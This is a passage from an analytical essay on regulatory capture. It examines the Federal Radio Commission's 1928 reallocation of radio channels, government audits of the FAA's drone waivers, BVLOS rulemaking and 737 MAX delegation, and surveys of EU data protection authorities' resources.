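Listeners gave their views in letters and telegrams, and a Commerce Department official spent several weeks reading 3,000 of them for the Commission. A common suggestion was to divide stations into big and little and give the big ones more range and better frequencies, which is roughly what the Commission later did. But broadcasters encouraged listeners to write on their behalf, so the letters are an uncertain guide to what the public wanted.

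Some of the Commission's members and staff came from the industry or soon joined it. Bellows had managed a station in Minneapolis and later went back to it. He told an audience in April 1927 that he knew many broadcasters well. Louis Caldwell, a lawyer, spoke for the *Chicago Tribune*, owner of the station WGN, at the first hearings in 1927. In April 1928 he represented several stations at a hearing on reorganising the band, and two months later he became the Commission's general counsel. Sam Pickard was one of two commissioners on the committee that worked out the new allocation in the summer of 1928. Early the next year he left to become a vice president of CBS, one of the networks with the most to gain from the allocation.

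### Moving 700 stations

The Federal Radio Commission's first steps were cautious. In April 1927 it moved 129 stations back onto regular channels and cleared US stations from the Canadian channels. On 15 June it gave almost every station a new assignment, with at least 50 kilohertz between stations in the same city. Reception improved in the cities but remained terrible in the countryside.

When two stations broadcast on the same channel, small differences between their frequencies produce a steady whistle, which engineers call a heterodyne. The whistle carries much farther than either station's programme. A channel can therefore serve either one powerful station heard across several states or a few weaker ones heard only nearby. In 1927 most channels had too many stations for either arrangement to work.

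The Commission had said in May that no plan could end the interference unless it removed at least 400 stations. But the law gave it no means of buying stations out, and Sykes later told a House committee that refusing even 150 or 200 licences would have brought so many lawsuits that injunctions might have tied up the whole band. The Commission was set up to last one year and had no lawyers and hardly any money, so it could not have fought them.

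Congress was unimpressed. Ewin Davis, a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, accused the Commission of serving the large broadcasters and neglecting the South. His amendment, which became law on 28 March 1928, required it to give each zone an equal share of licences, frequencies, broadcasting hours and power, and then to divide each zone's share among its states by population. The Federal Radio Commission reported how things stood that June:

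| Zone | Population (millions) | Area (thousand square miles) | Stations | Total power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Northeast) | 27.4 | 129 | 128 | 228,135 |
| Second (Pennsylvania and Virginia to Michigan) | 28.1 | 248 | 112 | 109,990 |
| Third (South) | 28.1 | 762 | 116 | 59,535 |
| Fourth (Midwest) | 26.8 | 658 | 206 | 162,805 |
| Fifth (West) | 11.3 | 1,774 | 134 | 67,145 |

The South had almost a quarter of the population but less than a tenth of the broadcasting power, so Davis had a real grievance. But his remedy, an equal share of channels for each zone, was crude. It made little engineering sense for either the northeastern zone or the western one, which was nearly fourteen times the size and had fewer than half as many people.

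Two days after the amendment passed, a group of engineers offered the Commission two sample plans. One reserved 50 of the 90 available channels for exclusive use by one powerful station each, and 36 for regional stations. The other had 30 exclusive channels and 56 regional ones. Both left four channels for small local stations. A conference of engineers that Dellinger chaired on 6 April preferred the plan with 50 exclusive channels. That plan would have allowed at most 340 stations, about half the existing number, according to *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*. The National Association of Broadcasters and two trade associations asked for as little change as the law would permit. Davis also disliked the engineers' plan because he thought it had too many national stations.

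The Commission began by reducing the number of stations. General Order 32, of 25 May 1928, required 164 of them to prove that they served the public. Of these, 91 were in the Midwest and none were in the South. About 110 stations sent someone to Washington for the hearings, which ran for two weeks in July, often until late in the evening. In August the Commission announced that it would take no action against 81 of the stations, cut the power of 12, put 4 on probation and let 5 survive by merging with others. The other 62 closed. Of those, 32 had failed to make a case and 4 had surrendered their licences, so the Commission closed only 26 after considering their arguments.

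By October, only one station had taken its case to the appeals court, and it lost. The Commission also won most of its later cases. Sykes's fear of lawsuits was reasonable before any court had interpreted the new law, but it turned out to be exaggerated.

General Order 40 followed on 30 August. It divided the 90 channels like this:

- Forty cleared channels, eight for each zone, went to powerful stations that could reach rural listeners.
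- Thirty-five channels, seven for each zone, went to regional stations of up to 1,000 watts, usually with two or three on a channel.
- Five more channels took stations of up to 1,000 watts in every zone.
- Four took stations of 5,000 watts in two or more zones.
- Six took small local stations in every zone.

The Commission then fitted each surviving station into this scheme. It published the assignments on 10 September, and they took effect on 11 November. Before then, stations could test their new frequencies after midnight. Any station that objected to its assignment could ask for a hearing, and several hundred did.

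One of the five commissioners, Ira Robinson, voted against the plan. He thought Congress had wanted gradual change, and he wanted to limit the cleared channels to 10,000 watts. The majority allowed 25,000, and up to 50,000 as an experiment.

### Who gained and who lost

Rural listeners should have gained the most. The Commission estimated that reception would or could be excellent on 80% of the channels. The South and West gained channels and power. Chicago lost some of its share, and the magazine Radio Broadcast reported that most listeners had little sympathy for the city's stations.

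The owners of powerful stations also did well. The Commission denied that it favoured stations belonging to chains, as people then called networks, but it admitted that many had joined a chain soon after receiving a good assignment. It gave the example of a station in Superior, Wisconsin, whose power it had temporarily quadrupled so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his summer home. In September 1928 the Commission tried to restrain the chains with a rule that stations on cleared channels less than 300 miles apart could not carry the same chain programme, except for an hour each evening. Listeners protested, and the Commission postponed the rule within a month.

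Hazlett notes that the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933, or from about 13% of all stations to 7%. The Commission was only partly to blame. By the end of 1924 the Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities, so many had probably stopped broadcasting before the Commission existed. The stations that remained often had to share crowded channels, and many shut down because they were losing money.

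### Why historians disagree

The media historian Robert McChesney argues that commercial broadcasters won control of American radio through criteria that looked technical. The Commission preferred stations with good equipment, steady finances and regular hours, and network affiliates were more likely to have these than college stations. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* cites McChesney's observation that engineers with corporate ties dominated the 1927 hearings, and the Commission's list of speakers seems to support this.

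Hazlett starts earlier, with the Radio Act itself. He shows that people already realised that the government could create property rights in frequencies and let people trade them. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1959 that Congress regulated radio by mistake, because nobody had realised this. But broadcasters were already buying and selling channels, and in November 1926 an Illinois judge ruled in the Oak Leaves case that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first, and ordered a rival to stay 50 kilohertz away. Hazlett thinks that Congress passed the Radio Act to stop such rights from taking hold. In his account, established broadcasters got free licences and protection from newcomers, and politicians got influence over a powerful medium.

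Some of Hazlett's evidence is strong. In 1925 the National Association of Broadcasters proposed a licensing test based on "convenience and necessity", with due consideration for existing stations, and the Act adopted much the same language. The 1925 radio conference also voted against widening the band. The Commission said it refused to widen the band because doing so would inconvenience listeners, whose sets couldn't receive the new frequencies. Hazlett replies that listeners would have been better off if they could choose between keeping their old sets and buying new ones that received more stations.

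Free licences also gave stations a reason to compete for the Commission's favour. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), thinks this diverted effort into lobbying and encouraged favouritism and corruption.

Hazlett's chronology is weaker. Twight's *What congressmen knew and when they knew it* disputes that the Oak Leaves ruling caused Congress to act, because Congress was moving towards a radio law months before the ruling. The industry also lost an important fight when Congress created a commission, because RCA and the National Association of Broadcasters had wanted the Commerce Department to keep control of licensing. A year later the industry lobbied hard against the Davis Amendment and lost by a large margin.

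*Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) takes what the lawmakers said more seriously. It finds a recurring fear in the debates that whoever controlled the airwaves could control public opinion. Congressman Luther Johnson of Texas pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, others could start new ones, but nobody could start a new station once the channels were full. A market in frequencies would have solved the interference but not this problem. The fear also explains why the Act barred foreigners from owning stations, a rule that reduced the number of possible buyers and so did not help established broadcasters.

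Moss and Fein concede that federal policy favoured commercial broadcasters from the beginning. They also accept that self-interest may have played a part, and that the record would look much the same if the stated motives were a cover story, though keeping up such a pretence would have been remarkable. Their argument and McChesney's could both be right, because theirs is about why Congress passed the 1927 Act and his is mainly about what the Commission did with it.

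Hazlett (2014), a sequel to the 1990 article, returns to the question of intent by examining the Communications Act of 1934. Congress re-enacted the radio law in full in 1934, when it could see the results, and Hazlett treats this as evidence of which results it had wanted. This is some evidence, but legislatures often leave a law alone because changing it is difficult, and by 1934 the commercial broadcasters were far stronger than in 1927.

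The engineers had a strong case for clearing some channels, because people on remote farms could get good reception in no other way. But the Commission could not decide from physics alone how many channels to clear, or whether a cleared channel should go to a university or a department store. The engineers' own two plans differed on the number. The Commission's defenders say that physics left it little choice, but Hugh Slotten, a historian of technology, argues that the engineers' view prevailed because key commissioners hoped a technical solution would spare them a political fight.

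### Was it capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of a shift away from the public interest, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and helped to cause it. The test is easier to apply to the Commission's decisions one at a time.

The refusal to widen the band is the best candidate. Established broadcasters had opposed widening it since at least 1925 and said so at the hearings, and the Commission agreed with them within days. This is good evidence of intent and fairly good evidence of influence. The case is weaker because a commission that cared only about listeners might also have waited, since millions of people owned sets that could not have received the new stations.

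The evidence for capture is poor in the case of the cleared channels, the part of General Order 40 that critics most often cite. The idea came from engineers, including Dellinger, who worked for the government, and the National Association of Broadcasters complained that their plan was too theoretical. The association had many small members, so RCA and the networks may not have shared its view. Showing capture would require evidence that the networks got the plan adopted or influenced who received the channels. Pickard's move to CBS is a reason to look for such evidence.

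The Commission also left roughly 620 stations on the air, although its engineers had recommended no more than 340. Broadcasters had asked for this, and so had many members of Congress, whose constituents had favourite local stations. Congress could abolish the Commission by not renewing it. An outside observer could read the decision as industry capture, political control or both. It also kept many small stations in business, which does not fit the idea that the networks controlled the Commission.

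So the record is consistent with weak capture, in which the public got much better reception than in 1926 and the established broadcasters got more than their share of the benefit, but it does not prove strong capture. The timing also fits poorly with Bernstein's theory that commissions start out keen and drift towards the industry as they age. In its first month, this commission was already dealing mainly with broadcasters and agreeing with them on some important points.

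### The limits of a single case

Archives are useful for refuting claims about what people knew and when. Hazlett used them to challenge Coase's belief that nobody had thought of property rights, and Twight used them to challenge Hazlett's explanation of the Act. Archives can also show who spoke to an agency before it made a decision, which is hard to find out for most agencies today.

The records are less reliable about motives. The Commission wrote its annual reports for a Congress that was deciding each year whether to keep it, so it had good reason to describe its methods as scientific and its critics as few. In October 1928, for example, it told Congress that there had been fewer complaints about the new allocation than it had expected. The federal record also leaves out local regulation. Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Regulation Before Regulation*, points out that cities were regulating radio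 before 1927, which most histories overlook.

The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of a comparison case. The Commission did very little about the number of stations in its first year, then reorganised the whole band in its second. Between March and August 1928 it received confirmed members, a legal staff, an engineering division and a precise order from Congress. Any of these might explain the change, but they came so close together that we cannot tell from this one agency's history which mattered most.

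## Government audits of how the Federal Aviation Administration handled drones

### Who audits the FAA, and how

The best record of how the Federal Radio Commission made its decisions is its own annual reports. The FAA's record is less one-sided because two sets of auditors can read its files while the officials who wrote them are still in their jobs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) audits the department, including the FAA.

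The auditors read an agency's plans, guidance and case data, interview its officials and the people who deal with it, and compare what they find with a written standard of good management. The agency comments on a draft and says which recommendations it accepts. The auditors can't enforce the recommendations, but they publish the status of each one and may follow up for years.

GAO's *Drones* (2023) took 21 months. The auditors interviewed officials from four FAA offices, 15 drone industry representatives, eight participants in a pilot programme and representatives of eight cities and communities. They chose the industry representatives partly for having served on FAA committees or joined its pilot programmes, and took suggestions from the FAA. This made them less likely to hear from companies that had given up on the agency.

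The auditors are thinly staffed too. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 395 full-time positions in fiscal year 2025, compared with 55,820 in the whole department, and only five of its 24 audit reports that year were about the FAA. The office also has little protection from political pressure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Eric Soskin, along with the inspectors general of many other departments.

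### From exemptions to a general rule

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to draw up a plan by September 2015 for bringing drones safely into the national airspace. The same law let the agency exempt low-risk commercial flights from regulations written for piloted aircraft. The FAA granted the first exemptions in 2014, to film companies, and more than 5,000 over the next two years. Some of the old rules fit drones poorly. For example, drone delivery companies still need an exemption from the requirement to carry a flight manual on board.

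A rule issued in June 2016 ended most of this case-by-case work for drones weighing less than 55 pounds. A certified pilot could fly one for business without asking the FAA first, if it stayed in sight, flew by day and kept away from people on the ground. Flights outside these limits needed a waiver. The applicant had to describe the flight and show that it would be safe, and the FAA decided each case.

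DOT OIG's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) found that the FAA had refused 73% of requests for waivers to fly drones over people, out of the operator's sight or in other restricted ways. The agency had trouble explaining its refusals and had inspected few of the operators who received waivers. According to GAO, the FAA received 17,098 waiver requests in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, approved 3,492 and refused 10,712. Applicants withdrew most of the rest.

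FAA officials blamed most refusals on incomplete applications. But nine of the 15 industry representatives told GAO that the agency hadn't made clear what it wanted. One described a process of trial and error, in which applicants had to propose a safety measure and wait to hear whether it was good enough. The officials answered that they couldn't describe acceptable measures in detail because they were still working out how to judge them. For instance, no industry standards existed yet for equipment that lets a drone detect and avoid other aircraft. Clearer guidance could therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

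In January 2021 the FAA issued rules that allowed many drone flights at night or over people without a waiver. Rules for flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight took much longer. An advisory committee that the FAA set up in June 2021 reported in March 2022, and the agency then took more than three years to propose a rule.

| Deadline for the BVLOS rule | Who set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
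| Proposal by early 2024 | The FAA's own forecast | Missed |
| Proposal by 16 September 2024 | Congress | Missed |
| Proposal by the end of 2024 | The FAA's own forecast | Missed |
| Proposal by 6 July 2025 | President Trump | Published on 7 August 2025 |
| Final rule within 240 days of the proposal | President Trump | Missed, in April 2026 |
| Final rule by 7 December 2026 | Congress | Not yet issued on 3 December |

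The Part 108 rule would replace individual waivers with a general framework for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. White House officials have been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

A staff shortage explains some of the delay. In 2023 David Boulter, the FAA's acting head of safety, said the agency had produced a couple of thousand pages of regulation so far that year and that the "pipeline is only so big", according to Inside Unmanned Systems. But the FAA also changed administrators in 2025, and in January 2026 it reopened public comments on a dispute between drone companies and pilots that more reviewers would not have settled.

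### What the approval figures count

In June 2025 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published an audit of the FAA's work on drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). It found that approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. McNabb (2025) called this "substantial progress" in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*.

Approvals increased almost 22-fold from 2020 to 2023. If an official had to review each one and the number of officials stayed the same, a case that got 40 hours of attention in 2020 would get about 1 hour and 50 minutes in 2023.

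Most of the 26,870 approvals in the audit were almost certainly not separate decisions. The audit counted waivers, air carrier certificates and exemptions, according to Commercial UAV News (2025), although the article described the whole increase as one in waivers. The FAA had issued only 190 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) by October 2024. It had also issued six air carrier certificates to drone companies, and its exemptions for farm drones covered 38 models. Even if thousands of farmers used those exemptions, the total would fall far short of 26,870.

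Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* adds that the audit cited forecasts of over a million approvals by 2027. No office could decide that many cases by hand, and the figures would make more sense as a count of flights the FAA permitted, since its partnership programmes recorded about 129,000 BVLOS flights over several years. This reading is an inference, but the published figures do not support the idea that reviewers made 22 times as many decisions.

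Waiver applications are a better guide to the workload. *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, a trade association's article in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that the FAA approved 809 waivers in 2024, 203 of them for BVLOS flights. That total was 256% higher than in 2023, and the association estimated that the approval rate rose from 9% to 19%. These figures imply roughly 2,500 applications in 2023 and 4,300 in 2024, so the same staff would have had about 40% less time for each one. The FAA had handled more before, averaging 5,700 requests a year in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. The caseload probably fell because the 2021 rules made many waivers unnecessary, though BVLOS cases are harder than the ones that disappeared.

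The FAA has also shortened its reviews. Since April 2025, police and fire departments have been able to request a BVLOS waiver by email using a checklist. DroneXL (2026) reports that their earlier applications needed individual safety cases that took months. By December 2025 the FAA had approved over 1,000 BVLOS waivers, many of them probably through the checklists. Reusing a sound decision is sensible when staff are short, but any mistake in a checklist will recur in every waiver that relies on it.

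The agency has also started using AI to process waivers. According to Autonomy Global's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, an inspector may now get an assessment from a system trained on regulations and past approvals. That should help with routine cases, but past approvals are a poor guide to a new kind of flight.

Staffing did not stay constant. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, stepped down in January 2025, and the Senate did not confirm a successor until July. In February the government dismissed several hundred FAA employees on probation, and over a thousand others later accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay. It is unclear how many of them worked on drones. The FAA has since put a single division in charge of drones, and its *Drone Normalization* (2026) presents the past year as proof that the agency can "do more with less". It also promises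 a specialised force of drone inspectors, which suggests the agency does not have one yet.

### Plans without costs or milestones

In 2023 GAO compared the FAA's plans for drones with the seven elements it expects in a full strategy. The plans partly covered four: an account of the problem, a list of activities, a division of responsibilities and a discussion of outside risks. They had no mission statement, no agency-wide goals and no estimate of the money and people needed. The FAA accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. It was already writing a single strategy, but had postponed publication three times.

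Three of the four recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO. The FAA had given applicants a video and a list of questions to help them prepare, but it still hadn't explained how its offices divide up a review. GAO closed the recommendation to set up a formal procedure for learning lessons from drone work, but the FAA was not applying that procedure to the waiver reviews. The FAA's 2026 strategy has a mission statement, goals and milestones for each year to 2030, but it leaves out costs and staff numbers, the information an overstretched office most needs to show Congress.

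GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (February 2026) examines how a drone avoids hitting a piloted aircraft when nobody can see the drone. Many piloted aircraft broadcast their GPS position through a system called ADS-B, and a drone can carry a receiver to pick up these broadcasts. Drones are generally not allowed to transmit on ADS-B themselves, because there are so many of them that they could overload the frequencies. Gliders and many crop dusters don't transmit either, so a drone that relies only on ADS-B cannot detect them.

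Most of the waivers for flying drones beyond visual line of sight rely on ADS-B, although Transportation Department officials told GAO in December 2025 that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to avoid collisions. The flights may still be safe, because a waiver can add other conditions, such as staying close to buildings.

The FAA wants every aircraft, including drones, to share its position electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035. GAO found that the agency had not decided who would do what and had set no technical milestones beyond 2026. FAA officials said they had spent their limited resources on the BVLOS rule and on waivers. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to define roles, costs and milestones. The officials' explanation is believable, and it shows a problem for small technical offices, where individual cases take up the time staff need to plan a system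 that would replace case-by-case review.

### Relying on the industry

The FAA has partly made up for its shortage of staff and knowledge by getting help from the companies it regulates.

In its pilot programmes, the FAA gives participants permission to fly, and helps them get it, in exchange for data. One programme, BEYOND, began in 2020 with eight state, local and tribal governments and other public bodies, which work with drone companies. Its tens of thousands of flights produced less evidence than one might expect from their number. McNabb reports that two participants accounted for 95% of the flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Fewer than 2% took place without a visual observer, a person posted to watch the sky. Companies want to stop paying for observers, so the FAA most needed to learn about flights without them.

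Even that 2% is uncertain, because FAA records listed one operator as flying with observers, but the operator told the auditors it had flown without them. The FAA also stopped collecting data on the programme's economic and social benefits because its rule writers said they no longer needed the data. The agency accepted all seven of DOT OIG's recommendations and aimed to carry them out by the end of May 2026. In August the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) announced that it would double the number of lead participants.

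An agency that grants permits in exchange for data risks learning mainly what a few willing companies can show it. The FAA also made little use of information it already held. The National Academy of Public Administration's *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025), an outside review, notes that thousands of waiver applications describe the technology companies are working on, and that the FAA considered this material but did not analyse it systematically.

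The FAA's advisory committee on flying drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) included aviation associations, drone companies and public interest groups. Drones must currently give way to all other aircraft, but the committee recommended that piloted aircraft that do not broadcast their position should give way to drones. The FAA told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that this ignored the limits of low-flying aircraft without transmitters, and of police and military aircraft that have permission to switch theirs off. The FAA's proposed rule nevertheless includes a version of this recommendation, except around airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

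The proposal would benefit drone companies by reducing their need to fit cameras or microphones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Pilots' associations want drones to carry a second sensor of this kind. This is one of the stronger possible cases of regulatory capture in the audits, because an industry asked for a change and the FAA proposed much of it despite its own doubts. But the pilots are also an organised aviation interest, and the FAA reopened comments on this point. Congress and the president had also ordered the agency to make drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight routine, so political control explains the proposal at least as well as capture does.

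**Automated airspace approvals.** A drone pilot who wants to fly near an airport can request permission through a private company's app. The FAA decides in advance how high a drone may fly in each square of a map, and the company's software checks the request against the map and usually answers within seconds. The company exercises no judgement, so this is a fairly safe way to save officials' time.

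The system near Dallas gives companies more responsibility. In July 2024 the FAA (2024) authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace. They share their planned routes and keep their drones apart themselves, under FAA oversight. The FAA concluded from this trial that industry can "effectively self govern" many aspects of such a system. But the companies had strong reasons to behave well, because they had volunteered, the FAA was watching them, and a rule worth a great deal to them was pending. The trial shows that self-government is technically possible, but not how companies will act when crowded airspace makes cooperation burdensome.

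The FAA increasingly writes rules that specify a result and lets industry bodies set standards for how to achieve it. A manufacturer can then declare that its product meets an accepted standard, much as with harmonised standards in Europe. The FAA expects to certify the companies that run drone traffic services in this way. The agency avoids work it may lack the skill to do, but it has to know enough to notice when a standard is too weak.

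GAO's 2026 report includes the example of the radio beacon that identifies a drone in flight. A researcher tested whether pilots could use the beacons to avoid drones. Some beacons had enough range, but others met the same FAA standard with only a fraction of that range. The standard still served its purpose, which was to help police identify drones, but compliance with it is weak evidence that a product is safe for a use the standard's writers did not have in mind.

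### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA delegates most when it approves large aircraft. It authorises a manufacturer to set up a unit of its own employees to check tests, review calculations and approve parts of the design on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, as some firms pay their third-party auditors, and the FAA supervises the unit. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

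The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input, based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

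After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and that some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of problems and did not pass them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure in this role. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. DOT OIG concluded in 2021 that FAA engineers had only a limited understanding of MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a small change to an existing system.

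The strongest sign of capture in this record is that the agency's engineers were overruled when they opposed decisions the company sought. Much of the rest looks more like Laffont and Tirole's model, in which someone who has the evidence keeps it from the people who need it. Unlike the agents in that model, these agents already worked for the firm and needed no promise of a future job.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system. At large manufacturers, the FAA has to approve the individual employees who act for it and give them advisers inside the agency. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines, but Boeing still pays the salaries of those who work there.

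Defenders of delegation say the FAA has no alternative. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and had contributed to a long period of safe flying. Engineers at a manufacturer also know its designs better than any official could. If Boeing conceals a change, a government engineer may overlook it just as a company engineer might.

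This is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but it doesn't justify having more than 30 company representatives per supervisor, or supervisors who don't understand a system that can put the plane into a dive. Congress had also been pressing the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law that the president signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the agency had earlier taken back.

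The FAA had decades of experience with airliners before it delegated this much work to companies, but it is delegating drone work while its own expertise is still developing. Unless it hits a plane, a small drone can do far less damage than an airliner, which makes the risk easier to accept.

### What the audits miss

GAO and DOT OIG rarely assess whether the FAA's decisions were right. A strategy could contain all seven of the elements GAO looks for and still be a bad one. In 2023 GAO said it had not evaluated whether the FAA was dealing adequately with the technical challenges of drones. The audits of waivers show how many the FAA granted, but not whether the resulting flights had more accidents or near misses than other flights.

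The choice of interviewees also favours some complaints over others. GAO spoke to a few pilots' groups and local officials, but most of the evidence about waivers came from drone companies and their associations, which mainly notice delays. GAO couldn't interview the people who might one day be on a plane that hits a drone, because nobody can identify them in advance. The audits therefore cover the harms of moving too slowly in much more detail than the harms of moving too fast.

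Audits that measure only approvals and processing times are weak evidence about regulatory capture. If the approval rate for waivers really doubled between 2023 and 2024, applicants may have improved, officials may have become more competent, or officials may have lowered their standards to please the industry or the White House. Such an audit would count all three as progress. To tell them apart, auditors could take a random sample of approved and refused applications, remove the companies' names, and have engineers with no ties to the industry decide them again.

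## Surveys and enforcement records of Europe's data protection authorities

### What the GDPR changed

Europe has about thirty data protection authorities (DPAs) enforcing the same law, the GDPR, so they can be compared with one another. GAO had no similar agency to compare with the FAA. Several organisations have surveyed the DPAs since the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018.

Before the GDPR took effect, many DPAs had little power to punish violations. Ireland's could not impose fines at all, and Britain's could fine no more than £500,000. In October 2018 Britain's DPA fined Facebook that maximum over the leak of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The old law still applied because the leak happened before the GDPR took effect. The GDPR would have allowed a fine of up to 4% of Facebook's 2017 turnover, or about $1.6 billion.

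The GDPR also requires a DPA to handle every complaint it receives, to the extent appropriate and within a reasonable time. The DPA can deal with a trivial complaint briefly, but it can't ignore one to concentrate on a company that tracks millions of people.

The lead-authority rule was the most important change for Ireland. When a company handles data about people in several EU countries, the DPA in the country where it has its main EU base leads the investigation. Someone in Berlin can still complain about Facebook to the Berlin authority, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) investigates and drafts the decision. This spares companies from answering separately to thirty regulators that might disagree. Estonia had wanted the European Commission to enforce the law instead, as it does with competition law, according to Insurance Journal's *With Just Weeks to Go for GDPR, Europe’s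 Regulators Say They’re Underfunded*.

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and LinkedIn all have their EU base in Ireland, a country of about five million people that attracted many such companies with low taxes. The rule made the DPC pivotal for internet users across Europe, though its 2018 budget was only €11.7 million, less than a thousandth of Facebook's annual profit. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), found that 87% of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland concerned the same eight companies.

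### Asking the authorities about their resources

Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Reuters sent all the authorities four questions about how they would do their new job. Eighteen national authorities and six German state authorities answered. Seventeen of these 24 said they lacked the necessary money or would at first lack the legal powers, and 11 of the 17 expected to get both later. Some of the 17 were therefore only waiting for their parliaments to update national law. The DPC, whose capacity mattered most, declined to take part, citing the complexity of the issues.

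The European Commission's first review of the GDPR, in June 2020, found that DPAs' staff had grown by 42% and their budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance* (2020). The Commission also warned that Ireland and Luxembourg might need more staff and money than their populations would suggest. However, the *DPA Budget Staffing Whitepaper*, which used 2017 data from 90 authorities around the world, found that DPAs' budgets and staff closely followed a country's population and GDP.

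In 2020, Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, counted the technical specialists at Europe's data protection authorities. Only six national authorities had more than ten specialist technology investigators, and seven countries had one or two, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*. Half of the authorities received less than €5 million a year. Brave used the findings in a formal complaint to the European Commission against all 27 member states, so it was not neutral. However, a count of investigators is harder to slant than an opinion about whether there are enough.

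A year later, ICCL's *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) reported that 9.7% of 2,950 full-time staff were technical specialists, or about 286 people for the whole EU. This is not fully independent confirmation, because its co-author Johnny Ryan had been Brave's policy chief when Brave made its complaint.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, has surveyed them several times since 2019. In the 2021 survey, authorities' average time to decide a case ranged from two to 26 months, and cross-border cases generally took longer, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In the next survey, the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022), 77% of authorities said they had too little money and 87% said they had too few staff. Estonia's authority had lost more than 30% of its staff over two years because of workload and pay.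 Germany's 18 authorities could do only basic processing of complaints and data breach reports.

According to figures the EDPB gathered later, data protection authorities had 1,094 staff in Germany, 288 in France and 220 in Ireland (PPC Land, *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities*). Most authorities still said their resources were insufficient.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) used interviews rather than a questionnaire for *GDPR in practice* (2024). Researchers held 70 interviews across the 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. In most authorities, they spoke separately to three people: the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and an official who handled complaints or investigations.

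The interviews help explain how staff shortages affect enforcement. Because the law obliges DPAs to respond to every complaint, many put complaints ahead of their other work, and some had nobody left to start investigations of their own. FAA officials had described much the same problem with waivers. Several interviewees also said they had to recruit through general civil service competitions, which mostly attracted generalists whom the authority then had to train.

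### Can we believe them?

Authorities that want more money have a motive to report shortages. The DPC asked the Irish government for €39.8 million for 2026, an increase of more than a third, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). It pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people working on the Digital Services Act alone, while the DPC had 280 in total. But the DPC had not spent its full budget in some earlier years. It called those underspends historic and said that a government department had ordered it to pause recruitment for four to six weeks. It received an increase of about €3 million.

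The EDPB has the same motive. Its budget is part of the budget of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The Supervisor twice asked the European Commission to give both bodies more staff and money for 2023, and the Commission refused, as EFDPO's *Lack of resources puts enforcement of individuals’ data protection rights at risk* reports.

The survey answers are more convincing when they include details an outsider could check. In Lithuania, auditors at the justice ministry concluded in 2021 that the main data protection authority needed 32 more posts, and the government gave it 14. Italy's authority had 122 active staff in 2018 and told Reuters it needed 300. By 2022 Italian law allowed it 200 staff, but it had only 139. Its problem by then was at least partly recruitment, which a bigger budget would not necessarily have solved.

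The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights recommended that governments support independent reviews of data protection authorities' workloads. Such reviews would be more useful than another survey in which nearly every authority asks for more resources.

### Ireland's record

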